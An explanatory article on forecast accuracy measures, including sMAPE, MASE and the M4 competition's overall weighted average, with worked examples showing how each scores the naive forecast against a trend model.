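# Overall weighted average and mean directional accuracy: how two forecast accuracy measures work and what each rewards

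## Point forecasts, the naive forecast and a small worked example

A forecast accuracy measure is a formula that turns a set of forecasts and the values that later occurred into a single number for comparing forecasting methods. The overall weighted average (OWA) compares the size of a method's errors with those of a simple benchmark. The organisers of the M4 competition, a large public forecasting contest held in 2018, used it to rank the entries. Mean directional accuracy (MDA) measures how often a forecast gets the direction of change right, regardless of the size of its errors.

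The two measures can lead to very different judgments of the same forecast, especially the naive forecast, which predicts that future values will equal the last one observed. It often has small errors, but it predicts neither a rise nor a fall.

### Origins, horizons and test periods

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. A point forecast is a single number for one future value of the series, such as 1,200 units in March. Forecasters can also give a range or a full probability distribution, which carries more information. But *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) points out that many decisions and reports call for a single figure. OWA and MDA both score point forecasts.

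The forecast origin is the last period whose value the forecaster knows when making the forecast. The horizon is the number of periods ahead that the forecast covers. A monthly forecast with an origin in December 2025 and a horizon of 18 runs to June 2027.

A model that fits past data closely may still forecast badly, so testers hold back the last stretch of the series, build the model on the earlier data, and compare its forecasts with the held-out values. They can forecast from one fixed origin or from a rolling origin, which moves forward through the series and gives many overlapping tests. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes both designs and a common mistake, smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it, which leaks information about the test period into the model.

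### Mean absolute error and the problem of units

The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. (Some forecasters subtract the other way round, which makes no difference once the sign is gone.) Averaging raw errors hides inaccuracy, because an error of +2 and an error of −2 average to zero. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs first. For *n* forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ,

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

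The errors of +2 and −2 therefore give an MAE of 2.

MAE is in the units of the data, so it is easy to interpret for one series but awkward for several. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent for a product with average demand of about 2,000 but poor for one with average demand of 30. MAE can still be used to compare two methods fairly on the same series, because their errors share a scale. Averaging MAEs across series is a problem because the scales can differ.

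Suppose method P has an MAE of 1 on a series in tonnes and 20 on a series that counts visitors, while method Q has 2 and 18. The averages are 10.5 for P and 10 for Q, so Q looks better. If we measure the first series in kilograms instead, the averages become 510 for P and 1,009 for Q, so P looks better even though neither method's forecasts have changed.

When all series share a unit, averaging their errors is no longer arbitrary, but series with large values can still dominate the average. If one product sells in the thousands and another in the tens, the first will determine the result of almost any comparison of average errors. Sometimes people want this. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), a note on scoring COVID-19 forecasts for US states, acknowledges that larger states dominate the average absolute error, but argues that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur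 should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. This argument works because every series counts deaths, and a death in one state matters as much as a death in another. It doesn't apply to a collection that mixes exchange rates, hotel bookings and factory output, which needs error measures without units. Both components of OWA are of this type.

### The naive and seasonal naive forecasts

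The naive forecast, also called the no-change or random walk forecast, sets every future value equal to the last observed value. If y(T) is the value at the origin, the forecast for every horizon h is y(T). Forecasts from a fixed origin form a flat line, while those from a rolling origin repeat the series one step late. The rolling forecasts can look impressive on a chart because, as Hewamalage and colleagues explain, the eye picks up the short horizontal gap between the two curves, while the error is the vertical gap.

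For seasonal data, the seasonal naive forecast sets each future value equal to the last observed value from the same season, so next January's forecast is last January's figure. If a business had sales of 20, 50, 30 and 10 in its last four quarters, the naive forecast is 10 for each of the next four, which is far too low for the first three if the pattern repeats. The seasonal naive forecast is 20, 50, 30 and 10. If the horizon is longer than one seasonal cycle, the same values repeat.

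Neither forecast requires a model or an estimate, and each takes only a moment to compute. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter from the same textbook, recommends starting with such methods, partly because they give a baseline for more complicated ones. The chapter cites Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across multiple businesses did not improve on the naive forecast.

### Why the naive forecast is hard to beat

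There is one kind of series on which the naive forecast is provably as good as any forecast from past values. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous value plus an unpredictable step:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + e(t + 1)

"Without drift" means that the steps have no tendency to go up or down. Suppose that they are independent of each other and symmetrical around zero, as they are if each comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Then the value h periods after the origin is

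y(T + h) = y(T) + e(T + 1) + … + e(T + h)

Every value before y(T) has dropped out, so the earlier history doesn't help with the forecast. The sum of the steps is symmetrical around zero, so the series is as likely to end above y(T) as below it, and y(T) is therefore the median of the possible outcomes.

The median is the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error. Raising the forecast slightly above the median increases the error by the size of the change whenever the outcome is at or below the median, which happens at least half the time. In the remaining cases, the error can shrink by at most the same amount. Raising the forecast therefore cannot reduce the expected error, and the same reasoning applies to lowering it. Gneiting states the general result that, under absolute error, the best point forecast is any median of the forecaster's distribution for the outcome.

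Suppose a series stands at 100 and a fair coin toss decides whether it moves up or down by 1 each period. After two periods it is at 98 with probability 1/4, at 100 with probability 1/2 and at 102 with probability 1/4. A forecast of 100 has an expected absolute error of 1, compared with 1.5 for a forecast of 101 and 2 for a forecast of 102. A forecast further from 100 will sometimes be closer to the outcome, but its average error over many trials will be larger.

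The argument covers only forecasts that use the series' own past, so someone with news about the next step could do better. If the series drifts upward by an average of d each period, the naive forecast is too low by h × d on average. If the steps average zero but are lopsided, the median moves away from y(T), so the last value is no longer the best forecast under absolute error.

Simulation results match the theory. Hewamalage and colleagues generated a random walk and forecast 60 steps from a fixed origin, scoring the results by root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight than MAE does. The naive forecast scored 3.04, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 3.18, and a neural network scored 35.22.

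Real series are rarely exact random walks, but prices in liquid markets come close. The same authors retested Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, on an exchange-rate data set that its developers had used without including the naive forecast. At a horizon of 720 days, the naive forecast had an MAE of 0.694, against 0.963 for Autoformer in their rerun and 0.941 in the original paper. The naive forecast was also more accurate at the three shorter horizons.

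Newer models also have difficulty beating the naive forecast. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested five foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many series and then applied to new ones. The models forecast the prices of two US stock-index futures 5 to 120 minutes ahead, and Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before opening the test set. Across 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market, none had a lower MAE than the naive forecast, though the best came within 1% of it. The forecasts correlated with actual price levels at above 0.9996, but this doesn't show skill, because the naive forecast's correlation was even higher.

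*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) reports slightly more favourable results for individual shares, with some "sparse and small" gains over the random walk.

Outside finance, how hard the naive forecast is to beat depends on the data. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) reports that few methods beat it on the yearly series in a tourism forecasting competition. Models do better on monthly economic and business data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, found that Google's TimesFM-3, a foundation model, was more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on about 80% of 1,000 monthly series from M4. The naive forecast is therefore a benchmark for models, and a good model beats it on many kinds of data.

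### The M4 competition

M4 was the fourth in a series of contests founded by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. It ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Its purpose was to find the most accurate forecasting methods for different types of data. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that the organisers drew the 100,000 time series at random from a database of 900,000. Most came from economics, finance, demographics and industry.

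Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, set out the basic dimensions of the data:

| Frequency | Number of series | Shortest history | Longest history | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13 | 835 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16 | 866 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42 | 2,794 | 18 |
| Weekly | 359 | 80 | 2,597 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93 | 9,919 | 14 |
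| Hourly | 414 | 700 | 960 | 48 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the total, so they dominate any overall result. A complete entry required about 1.28 million point forecasts, two-thirds of them for monthly series. Entrants saw only the history of each series. The organisers released the test data on 4 July, after the contest had closed. The series were anonymous apart from a broad category such as finance or industry, so entrants could make little use of outside knowledge.

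Castle and colleagues also measured how strongly each value in M4 depends on the one before. They regressed the logarithm of each value on the logarithm of the previous value, and the estimated coefficients clustered near one at every frequency. A random walk in logarithms, with or without drift, has a coefficient of one. The last observed value is therefore usually a sensible starting point for a forecast, but the M4 series are not all random walks, since many have trends or seasonal patterns that a model can exploit.

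One of M4's benchmark methods was Naive2, a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality. OWA measures a method's errors relative to Naive2's. Only one of the six pure machine-learning methods in the contest was more accurate than Naive2, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Press Release* (2018). Researchers still use M4 to test models; Ebrahim and colleagues used its series and scoring rules to judge models from 2026.

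### A worked example

The following invented series is small enough to check by hand. Its history has six values:

96, 98, 97, 99, 98, 100

The forecast origin is period 6, when the series stands at 100, and the horizon is four periods. The naive forecast is 100 throughout. The competing forecast comes from a trend model, which projects a continued rise. The table compares both forecasts with the actual values.

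| | Period 7 | Period 8 | Period 9 | Period 10 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 101 | 102 | 101 | 103 | |
| Naive forecast | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| Absolute error, naive | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Trend model | 104 | 106 | 107 | 108 | |
| Absolute error, trend model | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |

The naive forecast's errors add up to 7, so its MAE is 7 / 4 = 1.75. The trend model's errors add up to 18, so its MAE is 18 / 4 = 4.5. By this measure the naive forecast is more accurate, with an average error well under half the trend model's.

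Yet all four actual values are above 100, and only the trend model forecast a rise. Its forecasts rose too steeply, by 8 over the four periods, while the series rose by 3. The naive forecast was closer to the actual value in every period, though it never predicted a rise.

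## Symmetric MAPE and MASE: two errors without units

To avoid MAE's problem with units, an error measure has to divide the errors by a quantity from the same series. Both components of OWA do this. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average size of the actual value and the forecast. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the errors by the average amount the series changed in the past.

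### The sMAPE formula

An older measure, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), divides each absolute error by the actual value. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 has an error of 10%. sMAPE puts the average of the actual value and the forecast in place of the actual value. For a horizon of H periods, Castle and colleagues give M4's formula as

sMAPE = (100% / H) × Σ |yₕ − fₕ| / ((|yₕ| + |fₕ|) / 2)

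yₕ is the actual value h periods after the forecast origin, fₕ is the forecast for that period, and the sum runs from h = 1 to H. The table below applies the formula to the worked example.

| | Period 7 | Period 8 | Period 9 | Period 10 | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, naive | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Average of actual and forecast | 100.5 | 101 | 100.5 | 101.5 | |
| Percentage error, naive | 1.00% | 1.98% | 1.00% | 2.96% | 1.73% |
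| Absolute error, trend model | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | |
| Average of actual and forecast | 102.5 | 104 | 104 | 105.5 | |
| Percentage error, trend model | 2.93% | 3.85% | 5.77% | 4.74% | 4.32% |

The naive forecast is again more accurate, but by slightly less. The trend model's MAE is 2.57 times the naive forecast's, and its sMAPE is 2.50 times as high. The trend model's forecasts were too high, which increased the numbers that sMAPE divides its errors by.

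### One name for several formulas

*Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, traces sMAPE to Scott Armstrong in 1985. Armstrong had noticed that MAPE favours forecasts below the actual value. In a later example from Spyros Makridakis, an actual value of 150 and a forecast of 100 give a MAPE of 33%, but swapping the two numbers raises it to 50%, although the forecast misses by 50 both times. Armstrong's "adjusted MAPE" divides the error by the average of the actual and forecast values, which gives 40% in both cases. Makridakis proposed almost the same formula in 1993 under the name "symmetric MAPE", without crediting Armstrong.

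The versions differ mainly in how they handle negative numbers. In the table, which follows Hyndman's account, y is the actual value, f is the forecast and "abs" means absolute value. The last two columns show each version's result for an actual value of 10.

| Version | Absolute error divided by | Forecast of 12 | Forecast of −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) and the report on M3 (2000) | (y + f) / 2 | 18.2% | −2,200% |
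| Flores (1986) | y + f | 9.1% | −1,100% |
| Makridakis (1993) | abs(y + f) / 2 | 18.2% | 2,200% |
| Chen and Yang (2004) and M4 | (abs(y) + abs(f)) / 2 | 18.2% | 200% |

When all the numbers are positive, the versions agree, except for Flores's, which gives half the value of the others. With a negative forecast they can differ greatly, and a "percentage error" of −2,200% has no sensible meaning. This mattered in M3, the competition before M4, because some entrants submitted negative forecasts for positive data. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any definition.

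Later accounts differ on which formula M3 used. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) attribute the version with separate absolute values to M3, but according to Hyndman the M3 report has no absolute values in the denominator.

The confusion has carried over into software and newer research. The documentation for the permetrics software library gives four variants of sMAPE because the literature conflicts. It attributes a formula with absolute values to Armstrong, though Hyndman says Armstrong's formula had none. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025), which scores answers to questions about time, uses a version that runs from 0% to 100%, so a score of 30% in that paper would be 60% on M4's scale. It helps to check the formulas before comparing sMAPE figures from two papers.

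### Why sMAPE is not symmetric

Suppose the actual value is 100. A forecast of 120 and a forecast of 80 both miss by 20, but their percentage errors are

20 / ((100 + 120) / 2) = 20 / 110 = 18.2%

20 / ((100 + 80) / 2) = 20 / 90 = 22.2%

The higher forecast has the lower error because the forecast is part of the denominator. For any positive actual value y and any miss d smaller than y, a forecast that is too high by d has an error of 2d / (2y + d), and one that is too low by d has a larger error of 2d / (2y − d). Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed this out in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, and Anne Koehler made the same point in a 2001 commentary on M3.

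The difference between forecasting too high and too low hardly matters for small errors, but it grows quickly as the errors get larger. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 102 and 98 have errors of 1.98% and 2.02%, while forecasts of 150 and 50 have errors of 40% and 66.7%. On positive data, sMAPE therefore penalizes large over-forecasts less than equally large under-forecasts, so a forecaster who wants a good score has some reason to aim high.

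sMAPE is symmetric in the sense that swapping the actual value and the forecast leaves it unchanged. Forecasting double the actual value therefore gives the same error as forecasting half of it. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 200 and 50 both give an error of 66.7%. MAPE gives errors of 100% and 50% for those forecasts, but it gives equal errors for forecasts of 120 and 80, which sMAPE does not. Hyndsight concludes that the right kind of symmetry depends on the problem. If a shop loses the same amount on each unit of surplus or shortage, its losses depend on how many units the forecast missed by, and neither percentage measure matches those losses across products with different sales.

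### Zeros, the 200% ceiling and shifted series

The distance between two numbers is never more than the sum of their absolute values, so each term in M4's sMAPE is at most 200%. A term equals 200% when the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs, or when exactly one of them is zero.

This makes the measure nearly useless for data with many zeros, such as daily sales of a slow-moving product. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, notes that an actual value of zero gives the maximum error regardless of the forecast. If the shop sells nothing, forecasts of 1 and 1,000 both score 200%. The exception is a forecast of zero, which needs its own rule because the formula then divides zero by zero. *Time to Revist Exact Match* counts this case as an error of 0%.

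Values close to zero also inflate sMAPE. If the actual value is 0.1 and the forecast is 0.3, the symmetric error is 100%, even if a difference of 0.2 is trivial in practice. Because sMAPE has a ceiling, these values distort it less than they distort MAPE. Castle and colleagues simulated series that varied around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and scored one-step naive forecasts. The average MAPE was 648%, with a standard deviation of 27,743 percentage points between simulations, because a few actual values fell very close to zero. The average sMAPE was 109%, with a standard deviation of 71 percentage points.

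Converting kilograms to tonnes doesn't change sMAPE, because the units cancel out of the fraction, but adding a constant to the data does. A percentage error is therefore meaningful only if zero means "none of the quantity". If we add 900 to every number in the worked example, including the forecasts, each forecast misses by the same amount as before, but the naive forecast's sMAPE falls from 1.73% to 0.17% and the trend model's from 4.32% to 0.45%. The same problem occurs with temperature, because its common scales put zero in different places. A forecast of 12°C for a day that reaches 10°C has an error of 18.2% in Celsius, 6.9% in Fahrenheit and 0.7% in kelvin.

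Forecasters still disagree about whether to use sMAPE. The International Institute of Forecasters devoted a special feature of its journal *Foresight* to the measure in 2025, and *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025) opened the feature with a recap of the history. Kolassa calls sMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous" and says that it should not be used. All of the M4 competition's data were positive, so actual values of zero did not arise, but the asymmetry remains. The measure also still depends on the level of the series, so an error of 5 adds ten times as much to sMAPE on a series near 50 as on one near 500, even if both series fluctuate by the same amount.

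### The MASE formula

MASE avoids this dependence by dividing by past changes in the series instead of its level. Let the history have T values, and let m be the number of periods in a seasonal cycle, such as 12 for monthly data, or 1 if there is no cycle. The historical scale is

Q = (1 / (T − m)) × Σ |y(t) − y(t − m)|

where the sum runs from t = m + 1 to T. Each term is the error that a seasonal naive forecast would have made in period t of the history, or a plain naive forecast if m = 1. MASE is the MAE over the test period divided by this scale:

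MASE = MAE / Q

The history in the worked example is 96, 98, 97, 99, 98, 100. With m = 1, the five changes have sizes 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, so Q = 8 / 5 = 1.6. The naive forecast has a MASE of 1.75 / 1.6 = 1.09, and the trend model has a MASE of 4.5 / 1.6 = 2.81. Adding 900 to every number leaves both scores unchanged, because the constant drops out of every difference. So does multiplying every number by 1,000, because MAE and Q are both multiplied by 1,000.

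The choice of m can change MASE a great deal. Suppose a business has quarterly sales of 20, 50, 30 and 10 in one year and 22, 53, 31 and 12 in the next. With m = 4, the changes have sizes 2, 3, 1 and 2, so Q is 2. With m = 1, Q is 22, because sales swing widely from one quarter to the next. A forecast with an MAE of 4 therefore has a MASE of 2 with m = 4 and 0.18 with m = 1.

M4 set m to 4 for quarterly series, 12 for monthly series and 24 for hourly series. It set m to 1 for yearly, weekly and daily series, so any yearly pattern in the weekly data counted as ordinary movement. Castle and colleagues, who entered the contest, learned the values of m only after it ended.

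The formula for MASE also varies. *Time to Revist Exact Match* uses the name "MASE" for a measure that scales errors by the mean absolute deviation of the data set, without using a naive forecast.

### Hyndman and Koehler's case for MASE

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced MASE and called it the best available measure. They objected mainly that the alternatives can be infinite or undefined on ordinary data. They tested a list of measures on a series from M3, the monthly returns on Disney shares, and the sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. The returns and the sales both included exact zeros, and the returns also included negative values. The M3 series had equal consecutive values, where the naive forecast's error is zero, so any measure that divides each error by the naive forecast's error in the same period would divide by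 zero. MASE was the only measure on the list that worked for all three series.

MASE, by contrast, divides by an average, Q. A single zero change in the history makes Q a little smaller, but Q is zero only if every change is zero. The actual values in the test period are not in the denominator, so they can be zero or negative without causing problems. The forecast is not in the denominator either, so a forecast that is 20 too high adds the same error as one that is 20 too low.

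Makridakis and colleagues, who organised M4, used MASE as well as sMAPE in their 2018 comparison of machine-learning and statistical methods, partly because sMAPE is asymmetric. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), which tests a type of neural network, still reports sMAPE, MASE and OWA.

### Why a MASE above 1 can still beat the naive forecast

Many papers interpret a MASE below 1 as better than the naive forecast and a MASE above 1 as worse, including *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (2023) and *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). The worked example shows that this rule is wrong, because the naive forecast itself has a MASE of 1.09.

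The numerator of MASE is the average error over the whole forecast horizon, which may be six years or 18 months. With m = 1, the denominator is the average error of one-step-ahead naive forecasts on the historical data. Forecasting several steps ahead is usually harder, so even an excellent method can score well above 1. As Hyndman and Koehler explained, a value of 2 means that the errors are about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors on the historical data. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), a study of monthly series, also calculates the denominator from the history and measures errors from 1 to 18 months ahead.

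A random walk shows how large the effect can be. If the steps are independent and come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the naive forecast's average error h periods ahead is √h times its average error one period ahead. Over a horizon of six, its expected MASE is therefore about

(√1 + √2 + √3 + √4 + √5 + √6) / 6 = 1.81

No forecast from past values can do better on such a series, yet this one would count as a failure under the simple rule. When m is larger than 1, the denominator grows too, because it measures changes over m periods, which are on average √m times as large as changes over one period. For a monthly random walk with m = 12 and a horizon of 18, the naive forecast has an expected MASE of about 0.85. So a MASE below 1 does not show that a method beat the naive forecast either.

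The next table gives this calculation for each M4 frequency, assuming a long history. The last column shows the MASE on the M4 data that Castle and colleagues report for Cardt, a refined version of their entry.

| Frequency | m | Horizon | Naive forecast on a random walk (expected) | Cardt on M4 (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 6 | 1.81 | 3.09 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 8 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| Monthly | 12 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
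| Weekly | 1 | 13 | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| Daily | 1 | 14 | 2.61 | 3.21 |
| Hourly | 24 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The two columns follow the same pattern but don't match exactly, because real series are not pure random walks. Cardt's MASE is above 2 for the three frequencies with m = 1 and close to 1 for the others. This difference does not mean that the method is three times better at monthly forecasts than at yearly ones.

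Castle and colleagues also ran a simulation that included the naive forecast. They generated 10,000 artificial series resembling M4's yearly data, each with 28 historical values, and forecast six periods ahead. The methods they tested included Slawek Smyl's, which had the best results in M4 for yearly, quarterly and monthly data.

| MASE | 1 period ahead | 2 periods | 4 periods | 6 periods | Average over all six |
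|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's method | 1.37 | 2.06 | 3.27 | 4.67 | 3.00 |
| Naive forecast | 1.63 | 2.71 | 4.94 | 7.51 | 4.46 |

Smyl's method scored above 1 at every horizon in the table and beat the naive forecast at all of them. Its average score was about a third lower than the naive forecast's.

To find out whether a method beat the naive forecast, we compare its MASE with the naive forecast's MASE on the same test period. On a single series, dividing one by the other cancels the historical scale and leaves the ratio of the two MAEs. In the worked example, 2.81 / 1.09 and 4.5 / 1.75 are both about 2.6. OWA compares a method with Naive2 in a similar way, using averages over many series.

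### Constant and nearly constant histories

MASE fails when the historical scale is zero, because any error in the test period then gives an infinite score. The scale is zero when the history never changes or, if m is greater than 1, when it repeats exactly from one cycle to the next.

Researchers deal with this in different ways:

- Castle and colleagues set the MASE of such a series to zero. This gives every method a perfect score on the series, so it lowers all the averages but doesn't change the ranking.
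- *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) and *Hopformer* (2026) treat the score as undefined and don't replace it with a number.
- *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) adds a small positive constant to the scale. The score is then finite but can be enormous. If the constant were 0.00001, an error of 1 on a constant series would give a MASE of 100,000, which could outweigh thousands of other series in an average.

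Nearly constant histories are harder to handle because the formula still gives an answer. If the history is 50, 50, 50, 50, 51, the scale is 0.25, and missing the next value by 5 gives a MASE of 20. *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series* (2021) warns that this makes MASE unstable as a training target and suggests dividing by one plus the average historical error instead. That fixes the instability but makes the result depend on the units again, since adding 1 to a scale in tonnes changes it much more than adding 1 to the same scale in kilograms.

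### MASE in tests of equal accuracy

One method will nearly always have a lower average error than another, even if only by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. It takes the difference between the two methods' losses in each period, averages these differences, and divides the average by an estimate of its standard error. If the methods are equally accurate and there are many forecasts, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 is evidence of a real difference.

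The test works only if the losses have a finite mean and variance. In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) argues that absolute scaled errors meet this condition whenever ordinary absolute errors do, because scaling only divides the errors by a fixed number. MAPE and sMAPE divide by a number that changes each period and can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a few huge values can make the test unreliable.

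Franses checked this by simulation. Each series was the sum of two equally important random inputs plus a little noise. Two models each used one of the inputs, so neither had an advantage. Each of the 10,000 trials produced 1,000 one-step forecasts. The test results followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, but were far from it for MAPE, sMAPE and errors relative to a random walk.

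The result for sMAPE does not directly apply to M4. Franses used the 1993 formula, which divides by the absolute value of the sum and has no upper limit. His simulated series varied around zero, where actual values and forecasts often have opposite signs and nearly cancel in that sum. M4's version cannot exceed 200%, so its mean and variance are always finite. Franses's argument therefore supports MASE but is evidence against only some versions of sMAPE.

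### Expected scores of the naive forecast

sMAPE and MASE divide by different things, so the same naive forecast can look good or bad depending on the kind of series. Castle and colleagues worked out the naive forecast's approximate expected scores for three kinds of data, one step ahead and with m = 1.

In a series with a stable level, the values vary independently around a fixed mean μ with standard deviation σ. Two such values differ by 1.13σ on average. This applies to both the past changes and the next one, so the expected MASE is about 1. The expected sMAPE is about 113% × σ / |μ|, provided σ is small compared with |μ|.

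A series has stable differences if its steps always come from the same normal distribution, as in a random walk with or without drift. The next step is about as large as the past ones on average, so the expected MASE is again about 1. The sMAPE depends on how far the series has moved from zero. If the series started at zero and rose steadily for T periods, its level is about T times the size of one step, so the sMAPE is roughly 100% / T. A longer history therefore gives a lower sMAPE, although the forecast is no better.

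When a series grows by a similar percentage each period, as prices and national incomes often do, sMAPE depends little on the length of the history, while MASE rises as the history gets longer.

The approximations replace the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages, so Castle and colleagues checked them with 100,000 simulated series for each case. The table shows some of their results for T = 15.

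| Kind of data | Average | Standard deviation | Simulated MASE | Simulated sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable levels | 10 | 1 | 1.14 | 11.3% |
| Stable differences | 10 per step | 1 | 1.00 | 6.9% |
| Stable growth (in logarithms) | 0.025 per step | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.3% |

For stable levels and stable differences, the simulated MASE is close to 1, as expected. The authors used the stable-growth case to try to match the scores of one-step naive forecasts on M4's yearly data, and they concluded that these series mostly behave this way.

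The effect of length is easiest to see without randomness. Suppose that a series grows by a constant rate g each period. The next change is g × y(T). The past changes add up to the total rise so far, y(T) − y(0), so their average is that rise divided by T. Dividing the next change by this average gives

MASE = T × g × y(T) / (y(T) − y(0))

Once the series is many times larger than at the start, this is close to T × g, so doubling the length of the history roughly doubles the score. With growth of 5% a year, the naive forecast's scores one year ahead are:

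| Years of past growth | MASE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 1.60 | 4.9% |
| 40 | 2.33 | 4.9% |
| 80 | 4.08 | 4.9% |

The forecast is too low by the same percentage in every row. MASE rises because the early changes, from when the series was small, lower the average past change that MASE divides by. Hewamalage and colleagues list as a strength of MASE that its scale can account for trends in the history. This holds for a series that rises by similar amounts each year, but not for one that rises by similar percentages.

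The same thing happens with methods that are better than the naive forecast. In their simulation of yearly data, Castle and colleagues lengthened the histories from 28 values to 250 but limited Cardt to the last 40. Cardt's sMAPE barely changed, from 13.87% to 14.00%, but its MASE rose from 3.22 to 16.62.

This matters when we average MASE over many series. Suppose two series both grow by 5% a year, one for 20 years and the other for 80. The longer one accounts for 72% of the naive forecast's total MASE. A method that improves on the naive forecast by 10% on just one of them therefore lowers its average MASE about two and a half times as much if that series is the longer one. If a series instead shrinks by 5% a year for 80 years, the naive forecast's MASE is only 0.07, so errors on that series barely affect the average. M4's yearly histories ranged from 13 to 835 values, so its average MASE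 could give very different weights to series that were equally hard to forecast in percentage terms.

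## How the overall weighted average is computed and what it hides

In M4, a typical method has an average sMAPE of about 12% and an average MASE of about 1.6, so a plain average of the two would depend almost entirely on sMAPE. OWA puts them on a common scale by dividing each by Naive2's score on the same measure, then averages the two ratios. An OWA of 1 means the method is as accurate as Naive2, and lower is better.

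### The calculation step by step

Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) quote the organisers' description of the calculation in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*. It has four steps:

1. For each series, average the errors over the forecast horizon. This gives one sMAPE and one MASE per series.
2. Average the sMAPEs of all the series, and do the same for the MASEs.
3. Divide each average by Naive2's average on the same series. The results are the relative sMAPE and the relative MASE.
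4. Take the mean of these two ratios.

As a formula,

OWA = ½ × (mean sMAPE / Naive2's mean sMAPE + mean MASE / Naive2's mean MASE)

The organisers illustrated this with a method that has an average sMAPE of 12.65% and an average MASE of 1.63, while Naive2 has 13.56% and 1.91:

Relative sMAPE = 12.65 / 13.56 = 0.93

Relative MASE = 1.63 / 1.91 = 0.85

OWA = (0.93 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.89

By this measure the method is about 11% more accurate than Naive2. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from MASE.

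The series in the worked example has no seasonality, so Naive2 is the same as the naive forecast and has an OWA of 1. The trend model's sMAPE is 2.50 times the naive forecast's, and its MASE is 2.57 times the naive forecast's, so its OWA, calculated from the unrounded ratios, is 2.53.

The calculation averages errors within each series first, so each series counts once, however many forecasts it needs. Monthly series account for 68% of the individual forecasts in M4 but only 48% of the series. A yearly forecast is one of six for its series and a monthly forecast is one of 18, so a yearly forecast has three times the weight of a monthly one.

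The scoring code in Hugging Face's *m4 summary* follows the same order. It multiplies the average scores for yearly, quarterly and monthly series by the number of series in each group, pools the results, and then divides by Naive2's scores.

### How Naive2 adjusts for seasonality

Yearly series have no seasonal cycle, so for them Naive2 is simply the naive forecast. For a series with S periods in its cycle, such as four for quarterly data, Naive2 starts with a statistical test. Let r(j) be the correlation between the series and its own values j periods earlier, and let T be the length of the history. Castle and colleagues give the test statistic as

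R = T × r(S)² / (1 + 2 × [r(1)² + … + r(S − 1)²])

A high correlation at a lag of one cycle suggests seasonality. Naive2 treats the series as seasonal if the test is significant at the 10% level, which means R is above about 2.71.

If the series passes the test, Naive2 estimates a factor for each season. It first divides each value by a moving average over one full seasonal cycle centred on it. The ratio is above 1 in a busy season and below 1 in a quiet one. Naive2 averages the ratios for each season over the history, then rescales these averages to have a mean of 1, which gives the factors. It divides the series by the factors to remove the seasonal pattern and uses the last adjusted value as the forecast for every future period. It then multiplies each forecast by the factor for its season to restore the pattern.

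Naive2 takes the current level from the latest value and the seasonal pattern from the whole history. Suppose a shop's seasonal factors for the four quarters are 0.8, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.5, and it sold 10 units in the last quarter of the year. The seasonally adjusted value is 10 / 0.5 = 20, and multiplying it by each factor gives forecasts of 16, 32, 22 and 10 for the next four quarters. A seasonal naive forecast would repeat last year's four figures.

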